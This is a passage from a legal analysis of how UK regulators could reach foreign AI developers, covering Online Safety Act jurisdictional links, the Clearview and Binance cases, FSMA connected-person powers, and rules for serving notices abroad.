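| Chatbot that searches the live web | Yes | It is a search service |
| Chatbot whose users can share its output with each other on the service | Yes | It is a user-to-user service |
| Chatbot that publishes pornographic images, video or audio | Yes, at least for age checks | The Act's separate rules on pornography apply |
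| Chatbot that answers only from its own model, with no sharing or pornography | No | It fits none of the three categories |
| Weights that people download and run themselves | Not as such | A file isn't an internet service, though the site offering it may be one |
| Model that only the developer's own staff use | No | There is no service to the public, and the Act exempts internal business tools |

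Ofcom had to apply these distinctions in early 2026 to sexualised images made with Grok. It investigated X because people share content there. But according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, it decided in early February not to investigate xAI over the standalone Grok app. Grok could produce the same kind of image in both products, but Ofcom treated them differently because of what users could do with each.

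The Online Safety Act may not cover a chatbot's answers even where it covers the service. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is the kind of content that triggers the safety duties. If it isn't, Ofcom could still send the provider a notice, but would find it harder to explain which duty it was checking.

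The UK government promised in February 2026 to make all chatbot providers comply with the illegal content duties. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gave ministers the power to do this by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend that Act by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The regulations' purpose must be to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services for "priority offences", a list of serious crimes that includes terrorism and child sexual abuse.

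An "AI service" for this purpose is any internet service that can generate AI content, so a standalone chatbot qualifies. The regulations can give Ofcom its usual information and enforcement powers over these services in relation to the new duties, but Ofcom doesn't have those powers yet. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use section 216A, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf.

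When ministers set the UK links for foreign AI services, section 216A requires their regulations to include provision equivalent to all three links in section 4. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written while the bill was in the Lords, described only the link based on availability and risk, but the Act as passed also requires the links based on user numbers and target markets.

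### The problem of a model that nobody uses yet

All three links depend on a service that people can use, but an access notice would be most useful before a model is part of such a service. Suppose an American developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in June. In April and May its engineers, including a few in its London office, use the model to write code. The model has no outside users, and the exemption for internal business tools would probably keep the London engineers from counting as users.

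The target-market link seems to fail too, though less clearly because the developer may already have decided to sell the model in Britain. Section 4 refers to the target market of a "service", and the Act defines an internet service as one made available by means of the internet, which a model awaiting launch is not. The third link fails more clearly, because it requires that individuals can use the service in the UK.

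The planned regulations cannot do much about this. They must use equivalent links for foreign services, and they can regulate only AI services, which are internet services by definition. Ministers would need a new Act to get a general power to examine unreleased models from abroad.

Ofcom may be able to reach the developer through its existing products. ChatGPT searches the web and has many British users, so Ofcom can almost certainly send OpenAI a notice about it. The Act also requires providers to assess the risk of illegal content before they make a significant change to the design or operation of a user-to-user service (section 9) or a search service (section 26). Replacing the model behind a popular chatbot with a much more capable one looks like a significant change. Ofcom could ask to see the assessment and the test results behind it, and might require the developer to demonstrate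 how the new version behaves.

That power lets Ofcom ask questions before release, but only about illegal content on a regulated service. A tester who wanted to know whether the model could evade human control would have trouble tying the request to one of Ofcom's functions. The power also depends on the developer planning to change a regulated service. If the developer kept its new model for its own research, or sold it only to selected companies through a separate product, there might be no change to assess.

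An AI statute could avoid that gap by attaching the link to the developer instead of the model. A company that already provided services to a significant number of UK users would have to answer questions about any frontier model it was building, wherever it planned to release the model. This test would cover OpenAI and Google, whose current products have many UK users. It would not cover a new laboratory whose first product was a dangerous model. It could also fail to cover a group that put its public chatbot in one company and its model training in another, unless the statute treated the companies as one.

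The other possibility is for the UK link, and so the duty, to begin when a developer plans to make a model available in the UK. That would cover the newcomer, but the evidence of its plans would be in its own launch schedules and draft contracts. The regulator would need a power to ask about those plans before it could show that the main power applied, much as Ofcom can ask about user numbers. A developer could also leave Britain out of its first launch and add it a few weeks later. AISI would then get access before British users did, but after the model was in use elsewhere, perhaps by criminals attacking British hospitals.

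This last difficulty applies to any link based on users or markets. Such a link works well when the harm comes from using the product in Britain, as when a child talks to a chatbot, but less well when someone abroad can use a model to harm people in Britain who have never heard of the model.

### Clearview AI: a link without British users

UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company that has no British users. The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. Under Article 3, it covers a company with no establishment in the UK if the company's processing of personal data relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK, or to monitoring their behaviour there. The monitoring test concerns the people whose data the company uses, who may not know that the company exists.

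Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, collects pictures of faces from public websites and social media, turns each face into a set of numbers and stores the results in a database of tens of billions of images. A client uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces, with information such as where the images came from. The clients work in national security and criminal law enforcement, and Wiggin's *The Upper Tribunal hands down judgment in The Information Commissioner v Clearview* describes them as foreign agencies.

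In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents in this way, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Commissioner also issued an enforcement notice ordering the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the Commissioner's decisions.

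Clearview won at the tribunal in 2023. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing related to monitoring people in the UK, so the territorial test was met. But the GDPR also excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal thought this protected Clearview because its clients were foreign state bodies. It concluded that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction to issue either notice.

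The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). The three judges read the exclusion as covering only activities over which EU member states had kept control. A private company doesn't come within it merely because it sells to police forces or security agencies. Clearview had argued that supervising its work would interfere with foreign governments and offend comity, but the judges did not accept that this took the company outside the law. They also rejected the Commissioner's reading of the exclusion. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal succeeded.

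On territory, the judges agreed with the First-tier Tribunal's result but gave different reasons. They read "monitoring" broadly, because computers can now gather data about huge numbers of people. It can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that someone may later use to profile a person, even if no human is watching. They also read "related to" broadly, so a company can be covered because its processing relates to a client's monitoring. Clearview therefore could not avoid being covered by arguing that only the police were monitoring people.

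The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide Clearview's other objections, on the basis that the Commissioner had jurisdiction. In December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, so its interpretation may not be final.

Frontier developers also collect enormous amounts of material from the web months before they release a model, and much of it is about identifiable people in Britain. The relevant activity can therefore take place while the model is still in training, so the timing problem is less serious in data protection law. But *Clearview* doesn't show that all such training is covered. It concerned a system built to identify individuals, and training a general language model to learn grammar and chemistry from billions of pages is much less obviously monitoring. The Commissioner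 might have a stronger case under the rule on offering services to people in the UK, if the developer is training the model for a product it sells there.

Data protection law is a poor substitute for an access power. The Commissioner can investigate how a developer uses personal data, which has little to do with whether a model could help make a pathogen. Parliament could adapt the idea in an AI statute by making training on British people's data a sufficient link to the UK. Nearly every frontier model would meet that test, but other governments might reasonably question whether a few British web pages in the training data should entitle AISI to examine a model's knowledge of virology.

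### Do user-based links regulate the whole internet?

Critics of the Online Safety Act complain that it lets Britain regulate websites everywhere. They include 4chan, an American message board that has refused to comply with Ofcom's demands. A website is open to the whole world unless its owner blocks someone. If every country applied its own rules to every site its residents could visit, a hobby forum in Ohio would have to follow British, Turkish and Indonesian law at once. Its owner could avoid this only by blocking countries one by one or applying the strictest rules to everybody.

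Being accessible from Britain is never enough by itself to meet any of the Act's three links, so the complaint, taken literally, is wrong. Section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives the Act's purpose as making internet services safer for individuals in the UK, and section 8(3) limits the duties on user-to-user services to their design, operation and use in the UK. Where a duty concerns users, it applies only as far as the service affects UK users. An American site can therefore change only the version it gives British visitors.

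A large company can do that easily, but a volunteer running a small forum may lack the money or the skill. The volunteer may decide it is simpler to block British users, or may follow the British rules for everyone. The complaint is stronger against the third link than the other two, because a site can meet the third link without seeking British visitors.

A company can show British users a different page, but this helps less when a regulator asks for information, because internal documents about how a service works usually cover the whole service. Clearview had a similar problem with data, since its database of faces isn't sorted by country of residence and it had no British customers to block.

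An access notice for a frontier model would be harder still to confine to Britain. A developer can make its chatbot refuse more questions from British users, but it usually trains one underlying model for all its markets. If a British test found a dangerous ability and the developer retrained the model, the change would affect users in every country. Waiting for the test could also delay the release everywhere, unless the developer launched elsewhere first.

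On the other hand, a notice that demanded only access would not restrict what the model could say to users in the United States. It would take up staff time and expose some secrets, but a single country's notice might well be tolerable for a company earning large sums from British users. However, thirty countries could copy the British statute, and each could send its own testers to examine the same unreleased model in the same few weeks. Each additional team would increase the risk of a leak, even if each country limited its duties to its own users. To reduce that risk, the governments would have to agree to share testers or accept each other's results.

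## Connected persons under the Financial Services and Markets Act

Regulators can also reach a foreign company through a licensed business that it owns in Britain, and financial regulators have been able to do this for a quarter of a century. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the UK, such as taking deposits or dealing in shares, without authorisation or an exemption. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

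An authorised firm has a permission that lists the activities it may carry on. Once the firm is authorised, the regulators can question it, its owners and the other companies in its group. Under the Online Safety Act, a foreign service's link with the UK depends on its users or its risks, whereas under the Financial Services and Markets Act the link is the permission that a firm in the group applied for.

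### Who has to answer

The main power is section 165, which lets either regulator send an authorised firm a written notice demanding information or documents by a reasonable deadline. The regulator must reasonably require the material for its functions under the Act. A firm that gives up its authorisation is still covered, because "authorised person" includes anyone who was ever authorised.

Section 165 also covers anyone "connected" with the firm. A person is connected if they are, or were at any relevant time:

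- a member of the firm's group
- a controller of the firm
- another member of a partnership to which the firm belongs
- a person listed in Part I of Schedule 15
- someone involved in running a trust for funeral plans that the firm sold or carried out

Section 421 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, in *Part XXIX Interpretation*, defines a firm's group to include its parent companies, its subsidiaries and other subsidiaries of the same parent. The group also includes any company in which one of these has a "participating interest", a long-term shareholding that brings control or influence. Under section 421A, a holding of 20% or more counts as a participating interest unless someone shows otherwise.

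A controller is, broadly, someone with at least 10% of the shares or votes in the firm or its parent, or with a smaller stake that still gives them significant influence over the firm's management. If the firm is a company, Part I of *Schedule 15 Information and Investigations* also includes as connected persons the firm's employees, and the officers, managers and agents of the firm and its parent.

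Suppose a holding company in New York owns a PRA-authorised bank in London and a software company in California. The software company builds the AI model that the bank uses to assess loan applications, and owns 25% of a start-up in Texas.

| Person | Connected with the London bank? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New York holding company | Yes | It is the bank's parent, and also its controller |
| California software company | Yes | It is another subsidiary of the bank's parent |
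| Texas start-up | Probably | A group company holds 25% of it, which is above the 20% presumption |
| Investor with 15% of the holding company | Yes | The investor is a controller |
| Holding company's finance director | Yes | Schedule 15 lists officers of the parent |
| Engineer at the software company | Not personally | Part I of Schedule 15 lists only the bank's own employees |
| Cloud company that rents servers to the software company | No | It supplies the group but does not own or manage any of it |

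The regulator could therefore send the software company a notice about the loan model, and the company would have to get the answers from its engineer. If the regulator had appointed investigators, they could question the engineer directly, because Part II of Schedule 15 gives investigators a longer list of connected persons that includes employees of sister companies. Section 175 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* also lets the regulator demand a document from the cloud company if the cloud company possesses it and the regulator could demand it from someone else.

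A notice sent to the bank does not bind the software company, even though the two are connected. In the car-maker case, the Court of Appeal held that one notice could bind a whole undertaking, but section 165 applies to each person separately. The regulator must impose the requirement on the software company itself, so it has to find out that the company exists and get a notice to it.

Lawmakers have also added some suppliers to the list of people who must answer. From January 2016, regulations added anyone who provides "any service" to an insurer, according to the notes in *Powers to gather information* (2021), an annotated copy of the section. From July 2021, an Act of Parliament did the same for suppliers to "FCA investment firms", a class of investment firm for which the FCA sets the financial soundness rules. These suppliers are covered even if they have no ownership tie to the firm.

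### Whether the power binds a connected person abroad

Section 165 does not state whether a connected person in New York has to answer a request, and the regulators' handbooks don't settle the point. The FCA's glossary follows the statutory definition of *connected person*. The FCA tells firms that it normally expects to give "a firm or connected person" reasonable notice of a request, and the PRA's 2014 version of this guidance used the same words, but neither passage deals with people abroad. *The Enforcement Guide* (FCA, 2025) says the FCA may gather information from foreign authorities as well as through its own powers.

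No reported case appears to decide the question. In 2010 the Court of Appeal let the FCA's predecessor collect documents from accountants on behalf of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the accountants were in London, so the judges did not have to consider a recipient abroad.

A foreign parent resisting a notice would first cite *KBR*, in which the Supreme Court refused to read a power to demand documents as covering a foreign company with no UK business. Like the power in *KBR*, section 165 does not specify its territorial reach. A court can also treat someone who ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse as if they were in contempt, which can lead to a fine or prison. This sanction is closer to the SFO's criminal penalty than to the CMA's civil one, although a judge considers the recipient's excuse before punishing anyone.

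The parent could add that regulators can get the information another way. Section 169 lets UK regulators use their powers to help a foreign regulator, and they may take into account whether that country would do the same for the UK. In *KBR*, the availability of mutual legal assistance weighed heavily against the SFO. But section 169 covers only requests made to UK regulators. When the FCA itself needs help, it depends on the foreign regulator's willingness and powers, so this route works fairly well when the information is held by a New York bank that American officials already supervise, and much less well when it is held by a company that no foreign regulator oversees.

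The regulator would have several good replies. First, section 165 itself also lets the FCA question the operators of investment funds recognised under sections 271A and 272. Those are overseas funds whose operators are usually abroad, so Parliament must have expected some section 165 notices to be sent abroad. The parent could answer that fund operators accept the consequences when they apply for UK recognition, whereas a sister company may not have applied for anything.

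The regulator could also contrast section 165 with section 143B of the same Act. Section 143B defines certain parent companies as those incorporated in the UK or with their principal place of business there, while section 165 uses the Act's general definition of a group, which has no such limit. But this contrast is poor evidence of what Parliament meant by section 165, because Parliament added section 143B some twenty years later.

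The purpose of the power gives the regulator a stronger argument. Foreign groups own many of the firms in the City of London, and decisions about a London bank's capital or computer systems may be made in New York. A power to question the bank's group would lose much of its value if it covered only the group's British members. As in *Jimenez*, the class of recipients is also limited, because each must have a defined tie to a firm that Britain regulates.

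A court might well distinguish between kinds of connected person. The case for reaching a controller is the strongest because the Act already regulates controllers directly. Anyone who wants to acquire control of an authorised firm must first get the regulator's approval, wherever they live. A controller therefore resembles the German car makers, whose conduct was already subject to British competition law. A sister company in California has broken no British rule and did not need the regulator's approval. It might still have to answer a notice, particularly about a system it built for the London bank, but the argument would rest only on the purpose of the power.

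### The licence as leverage

Regulators seldom need to win this argument, because the UK firm wants to keep its permission. To keep it, the firm must meet the Act's "threshold conditions", one of which is that the regulator can supervise it effectively. *COND 2.3 Effective supervision* sets out that the FCA must consider whether the firm's membership of a group, or foreign law that applies to a company with close links to the firm, is likely to prevent effective supervision. The FCA also considers whether it is likely to receive adequate information from those companies. The PRA applies a similar condition to the firms it authorises.

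The London bank's permission is therefore at risk if the New York holding company refuses to answer, even if English law entitles the holding company to refuse. The FCA also expects a firm to take reasonable steps to get the other members of its group to cooperate, including by opening their records and answering questions truthfully. A firm that doesn't take those steps can face disciplinary action, but not prosecution or contempt proceedings for that failure alone.

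These rules also slightly weaken the regulator's case in court. They show that Parliament foresaw that foreign companies and secrecy laws could obstruct supervision, and provided a remedy that applies to the UK firm. A judge following *KBR* might conclude that Parliament did not need to compel the foreign company as well.

The FCA used this leverage in 2021 against Binance, then the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The year before, a Binance company had bought EddieUK, a small authorised investment firm in London, and renamed it Binance Markets Limited. Meanwhile, the group's main website, binance.com, seemed to be offering UK customers crypto derivatives that the FCA had banned firms from selling to ordinary consumers.

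According to the FCA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2021), the FCA sent the London firm a request under the money laundering rules in April and a second under section 165 on 17 May. The FCA asked for the trading names and functions of every company in the group worldwide, and which companies UK customers were dealing with when they used binance.com. The firm replied to the April request that other Binance companies had "no involvement whatsoever" with it and that the website operated from outside the UK. Its answer to the May request, on 25 May, still didn't identify the company behind the website.

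A month later, on 25 June, the FCA barred the firm from carrying on any regulated activity without written consent. It gave three grounds: the firm had not used its permission for more than a year, the FCA could not supervise it effectively, and consumers needed protection. The order took effect at once, and the firm had 28 days to take the matter to a tribunal. The FCA went from a section 165 request to a sanction in under six weeks, whereas the SFO's dispute with KBR, Inc lasted more than three years.

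The FCA had sent both requests to the London firm, so nobody had to decide whether section 165 reached Binance's companies abroad. But the FCA imposed the ban without having received its answers, and the ban had very little effect on the group. Binance said the London firm had "not yet launched its U.K. business" (Fortune, 2021). According to the statement that the FCA made Binance put on its website, nothing would change for people using binance.com.

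Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the firm had complied with all the order's requirements, and that Barclays, NatWest and HSBC had blocked customers' payments to Binance after the FCA's warning. The banks' decisions probably hurt the exchange more than the loss of a permission it had never used. The following year, the FCA's *Recent statements by Binance and Eqonex Limited* said that the restriction was still in place and that the regulator's concerns would remain "until outstanding issues are addressed".

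The regulators' leverage therefore depends on how much the licence is worth to the people who have the information. A New York group that earns billions through its London bank would hand over a great deal of information rather than risk the bank's licence. The FCA or PRA would hesitate to shut a large bank over one missing document, because that would hurt its customers, but they can impose a milder measure, such as a limit on new business.

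### Copying the model for AI

In financial law, the power over "connected persons" depends on their relationship with an authorised firm. The UK has no equivalent of the authorised firm for AI, because nobody needs a licence to build or sell a frontier model there. A statute that let a regulator question "persons connected with an AI developer" would still have to define which developers it covered.

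A few developers may already come within section 165 by accident. If a technology group owned an authorised insurer, every company in the group would be connected with that insurer, including the one that trained the group's models. A developer outside such a group could still come within the section by selling its model to an insurer, as a supplier of "any service". In both cases, the financial regulators could ask only for what they reasonably required for their functions under the financial legislation. They could ask how a model decides insurance claims, but would struggle to justify asking whether it could help someone make a nerve agent.

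Section 165A also lets the PRA question anyone who supplies services to an authorised firm, and people connected with that supplier, but only if it considers that the service, or its failure, poses or would be likely to pose a serious threat to the UK's financial stability. That could cover a developer whose model half the country's banks relied on, but it wouldn't cover an unreleased model. The separate rules on critical third parties also address that kind of reliance.

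Parliament could create a legal basis for sending notices to AI developers by requiring them to register before supplying frontier models to UK customers, much as financial law bans unlicensed banking. To register, a developer would have to name its group companies and say which of them controlled the weights and which dealt with British customers. The regulator would have the answers that the FCA could not get from Binance, and could suspend the registration if the group later refused to cooperate. Once a developer had registered for its current products, the regulator could also ask about its next model before release.

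The alternative is to define a "regulated developer" in the statute, for example as any company that has trained a model above a certain capability and has a significant number of users in Britain. A developer that met the definition would have duties without applying for anything, so no licensing system would be needed. But the regulator would have no permission to suspend, and would have to rely on fines or some other sanction to make developers comply. Like Ofcom with its link test, the regulator might also need a company's own figures to show that it met the definition.

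With either method, Parliament would have to choose the anchor carefully. If it chose the developer's UK affiliate, the Binance problem could recur. Suspending an affiliate that only did research or sales support would disrupt the London office, but the American parent could keep supplying the chatbot to British users. If the registration belonged to whichever company supplied the service in Britain, suspending that registration would cost the group its UK revenue.

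The financial definition of a group would need adjusting too. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. If Microsoft's British company were the regulated firm, the 20% presumption would bring OpenAI into its group. If OpenAI were the regulated firm, Microsoft would be connected with it as a controller. Either result might help a regulator that wanted documents from both companies. But owning 27% of OpenAI doesn't mean Microsoft can give British testers access to an unreleased OpenAI model. The regulator would still have to work out which of the companies covered by the definition could comply with a notice.

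A group definition would be more useful where a developer had split its business between companies. A regulated chatbot company could not put the new model beyond the reach of a notice by leaving it with a sister company, because the sister company would be a connected person. To avoid repeating the uncertainty in section 165, the statute would have to say that connected persons include those outside the UK.

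It could also borrow section 166, which lets a financial regulator appoint an expert to report on a matter about which it could demand information from a firm or another business in the firm's group. The business and its suppliers must give the expert all the assistance the expert reasonably requires, and a court can order them to do so. A regulator that wanted specialists to examine a model would find that duty more useful than a right to documents.

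Powers over connected persons would not help against a developer like DeepSeek if the statute started only from UK companies, because DeepSeek may have no UK company for anyone to be connected with. Financial law also covers foreign banks that hold a UK authorisation themselves and operate in London through a branch. But a bank has to apply for authorisation, and a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download might never register.

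A rule that depended on having a UK company would also discourage developers from having one. A developer with a laboratory in London would face notices that a rival serving the same customers from California would escape, and it could avoid them by closing the laboratory. Parliament could prevent this by making the developer itself subject to notices, under a test based on its UK users or its plans to supply them, and using the connected-person rule to cover the rest of its group.

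## Serving a notice abroad and requiring a UK representative

Even if a statute clearly covers a foreign developer, the regulator cannot penalise the developer for ignoring a notice unless it served the notice in a way the law accepts. Suppose an AI regulator emails an American company on 1 April to demand access to a model due out in June, but its statute allows only hand delivery and post. The company can ignore the email without penalty. By the time the regulator spots the mistake and posts a new notice, it has lost some of the weeks it needed to test the model.

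### Three sets of service rules

British regulators have different rules for serving notices. Section 208 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* suits companies that have no British office and may try to avoid contact. Ofcom can post a notice to a regulated provider anywhere in the world if it reasonably believes that the provider or one of its officers will see it there. It can also email the provider's published contact address or, if there is none, any address that it reasonably believes will work.

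The rules on postal addresses are tighter for recipients that don't provide a regulated service, such as a developer that only rents its model to a British chatbot company. Ofcom must use the developer's registered or principal office. If the developer has no UK office, Ofcom can also use a place in the UK where it reasonably expects one of the developer's officers to see the notice.

*The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Service of Notices) Regulations 2001* work best when the recipient already deals with the regulator and has supplied an address for notices. If it hasn't supplied one, the regulator can use its last known address. Email is much harder to use than under the Online Safety Act. The rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Regulation 5 Service by electronic means of communication*, allows it only if the recipient has agreed in writing and provided an email address for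 the purpose. The sister company in California that didn't want to answer questions about a London bank would be very unlikely to agree, so the FCA would have to use post or hand delivery.

The financial regulations also set the day on which a letter counts as received. At first they did so only for letters to the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA), so a letter to New York had no set day. A Brexit amendment replaced the EEA entry with one for any address outside the UK.

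*Companies Act 2006, Section 1139* sets a general rule, not specific to any one regulator, for serving documents on foreign companies that have registered a UK establishment, such as a branch, at Companies House. The sender must first try a UK resident whom the company has authorised to accept documents. If there is no such person or they refuse, the sender can use any place of business the company has in the UK. In 2023 Parliament passed a replacement that drops this fallback and lets the sender use an address registered for the company itself, but most of it still had no start date in November 2024.

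| | *Online Safety Act 2023* | *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Service of Notices) Regulations 2001* | *Companies Act 2006, Section 1139* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address for post | For regulated providers, any address in the world likely to reach them; for others, a registered or principal office | The address supplied for notices; otherwise the last known address, or the registered or principal office in the UK | An authorised UK resident; failing that, any UK place of business |
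| Email | Published contact address, or another likely to reach the recipient | Only with written consent | Not mentioned |
| When a letter counts as given | When it would arrive in the ordinary post | Second business day after posting within the UK; fifth if sent abroad | When it would arrive in the ordinary post |
| When an email counts as given | 48 hours after sending | Next business day | Not mentioned |

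The "ordinary post" rule comes from section 7 of the Interpretation Act 1978. It applies unless someone proves that the letter arrived at another time or not at all. The Online Safety Act has the same exception for emails. A developer could therefore argue that Ofcom's message never arrived, but it would have to provide the evidence.

The three sets of rules can lead to different results on the same facts. Suppose a regulator leaves a notice for an American parent at the office of its London subsidiary. Under the Online Safety Act, that is valid service if the parent is a regulated provider and Ofcom reasonably expects the notice to reach the parent's officers. Under the financial rules it probably isn't, unless the parent has given that address for notices or does business there itself. The Companies Act rule doesn't make the service valid either, because a subsidiary is a separate company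 and its office is not an establishment of the parent.

The Companies Act rule becomes useful if the parent runs the London office itself as a registered branch. WLR Daily's *Teekay Tankers Ltd v STX Offshore & Shipping Co* (2014) reports a High Court ruling that a claimant can serve a foreign company at its registered UK establishment even if the claim is unrelated to that establishment. By the same reasoning, a regulator could leave a notice about a model in California at a branch that only sells subscriptions.

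### The notice handed over in London

In *KBR*, the SFO avoided sending anything abroad. Kelly and colleagues recount that it brought a draft notice to the meeting in London in July 2017. When it heard that KBR, Inc's board needed time to think, it added the name of the company's general counsel, Ms Akerson, and handed her the notice.

KBR, Inc argued that this was not valid service. It relied on the court rules for serving civil claims, and said that Akerson had passed the notice on to the company outside the UK. The High Court (2018) rejected both points. The Criminal Justice Act 1987 requires only a "notice in writing" and contains nothing about service, so the rules for civil claims were irrelevant. Akerson had come to London to represent the company, so the company was present there through her. The judges thought she had obviously told the company what was in the notice, and that it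 didn't matter where. They found "unappealing features" in the SFO's tactics, but these did not make the notice invalid.

On appeal, the Supreme Court held that Akerson's visit made no material difference, because the Act still gave the SFO no power to demand what KBR, Inc held abroad. The Court had reached the same result in *Perry*, where the agency sent its notices to a house Mr Perry kept in London, knowing that he and his family were abroad. The Court looked at where the people were.

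English judges had separated the two questions long before. In *Mackinnon v Donaldson, Lufkin and Jenrette* (1986), a claimant served a subpoena on an officer at the London office of an American bank, demanding records held in New York. The judge, Leonard Hoffmann, discharged it. He accepted that the bank was within the court's reach because it could be served, but said this did not mean the court could regulate everything the bank did elsewhere.

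If an AI statute expressly reached foreign developers, the High Court's reasoning on service would be more useful to a regulator, because it would remove an objection to how a notice was delivered. The Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom give a notice addressed to a company to any of its officers, including managers. If Pip White is an officer of Anthropic's American parent, as the signature on December's letter to Byrne indicates, Ofcom could address a notice to the parent and hand it to White in London.

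A regulator can sometimes serve a notice through an intermediary too. In *UKI (Kingsway) Ltd v Westminster City Council* (2018), the council delivered a property tax notice to a receptionist who worked for the building's managers. The receptionist emailed a scan to the owner. The Supreme Court accepted this as service on the owner, although neither the receptionist nor the managers had authority to accept the notice. The case involved a different statute and a British building, but it suggests that a parent company could struggle to deny receiving a notice that its London staff had forwarded.

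A regulator that also needs voluntary help would be unwise to make a habit of handing notices to visitors. The High Court refused to treat Akerson's attendance as part of KBR, Inc's connection with the UK, partly because executives would stop coming to such meetings if their attendance counted. AISI depends on developers' staff being willing to talk to it, and one surprise notice could lead them to hold future meetings by video.

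### Whether an official letter intrudes on another state

Under international law, one state's officials may not exercise their authority on another's territory without its consent. Governments and courts disagree about whether a regulator exercises authority there merely by sending a letter.

English judges have worried more about the threat a notice carries than about its delivery abroad. In *Perry*, Lord Phillips said that English law lets anyone "request information from another person anywhere in the world", in a passage the High Court quoted. He objected to the threat of prosecution. In *Jimenez*, where the penalties were civil, Lord Justice Leggatt saw no intrusion in HMRC's letter.

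An American court took a stricter view in 1980, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Federal Trade Commission for posting a subpoena to the Paris headquarters of Saint-Gobain, a French manufacturer. The judges distinguished posting a company notice of a lawsuit from posting it an order to produce documents, and regarded the second as an exercise of American power on French soil. But the ruling depended on what Congress had authorised, and that same year Congress expressly empowered the commission to serve such demands abroad. The US government therefore has weak grounds to object in principle when another country's legislature does the same.

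The Hague Service Convention of 1965 provides official channels for sending legal documents abroad, usually through a central authority in the receiving country. It also permits direct post unless the receiving country has objected. The United States has not objected, but China has. China's Civil Procedure Law also forbids foreign bodies to serve documents on Chinese territory without official consent.

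The convention applies only to "civil or commercial matters", however, and countries interpret that phrase differently. Many European legal systems exclude a public authority's use of its powers, while English law has tended to read the phrase more broadly. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the same phrase, in a statute on evidence for foreign courts, included a Norwegian tax case. But that case was already before a court, and a regulator usually issues a notice before any proceedings begin. The Council of Europe also made a separate convention in 1977 for documents in administrative matters, which suggests that governments did not think the Hague text clearly covered them. The United States is not a party to the 1977 convention.

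The Hague Convention probably does not govern an access notice. If so, a UK regulator could post one to a developer in San Francisco without using the convention's channels, but it would have no treaty to cite if the US government complained. Posting a notice to a developer in Hangzhou would risk a protest from the Chinese government whether or not the convention applies. If it did apply, the regulator would have to serve the notice through China's Ministry of Justice, which could easily take longer than the weeks available before a release.

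4chan raised some of these points in a lawsuit that it and another forum filed against Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. 4chan argued that Ofcom had emailed its notices when it should have used the UK-US mutual legal assistance treaty, so the notices had no legal effect in the United States. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*, 4chan also argued that only American courts could decide the point. Ofcom answered mainly on other grounds, including its immunity from suit as part of a foreign state and 4chan's right to challenge its decisions before the Upper Tribunal in Britain.

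The treaty argument looks weak. Mutual legal assistance is for criminal cases, but Ofcom was asking for information to supervise a website, although ignoring the request can be an offence. On matters where the 1994 treaty could provide help, it does require each government to consult the other before enforcing a compulsory measure against someone in the other's territory. That restricts enforcement more than sending a notice. The treaty is also not part of UK domestic law, as the High Court noted in *KBR*, so a breach would not by itself invalidate a notice in Britain.

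4chan's claim about legal effect in the United States is stronger, but it bears on enforcement rather than on whether Ofcom validly served the notice. An email that satisfies section 208 starts the deadline under British law and allows Ofcom to fine the company for missing it. An American court would have been no more obliged to enforce the notice if Ofcom had hired someone to hand it to 4chan's directors in person.

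### Requiring a representative in the UK

Parliament can avoid many of these arguments by making a foreign company appoint a nominated representative, a person in the UK who receives notices and deals with the regulator on its behalf. Two sets of UK rules already require this.

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 impose security duties on online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. A provider that has its head office abroad but offers one of these services in the UK must nominate a UK representative, unless it is a small business. The Information Commissioner can contact the representative instead of, or as well as, the provider, and can still take action against the provider directly. Training a frontier model doesn't bring a company under these rules. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud service, but the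 regulations concern the security of its systems, so an inspector would have trouble using them to ask what a new model can do.

With some exceptions, Article 27 of the UK GDPR requires companies that are subject to the law but have no UK establishment, such as Clearview, to appoint a UK representative. The Commissioner and members of the public can contact the representative about the company's use of personal data. The last Conservative government proposed to abolish this requirement, but its bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Labour's 2025 data law kept the requirement.

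The High Court considered what such a representative is liable for in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021). World Compliance, an American company, ran a database that businesses used to check customers for links to crime and corruption. Baldo Sansó Rondon, a businessman, objected to his profile and sued World Compliance's representative, LexisNexis's British company, for compensation and an order to correct the alleged breaches.

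Rondon's best argument came from a recital in the GDPR's introduction, which suggests that a representative should face enforcement proceedings if the company it represents breaks the law. Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim, holding that it had to be brought against World Compliance itself. She reasoned that if lawmakers had wanted to make a representative liable in the company's place, they would have said so clearly in the binding articles.

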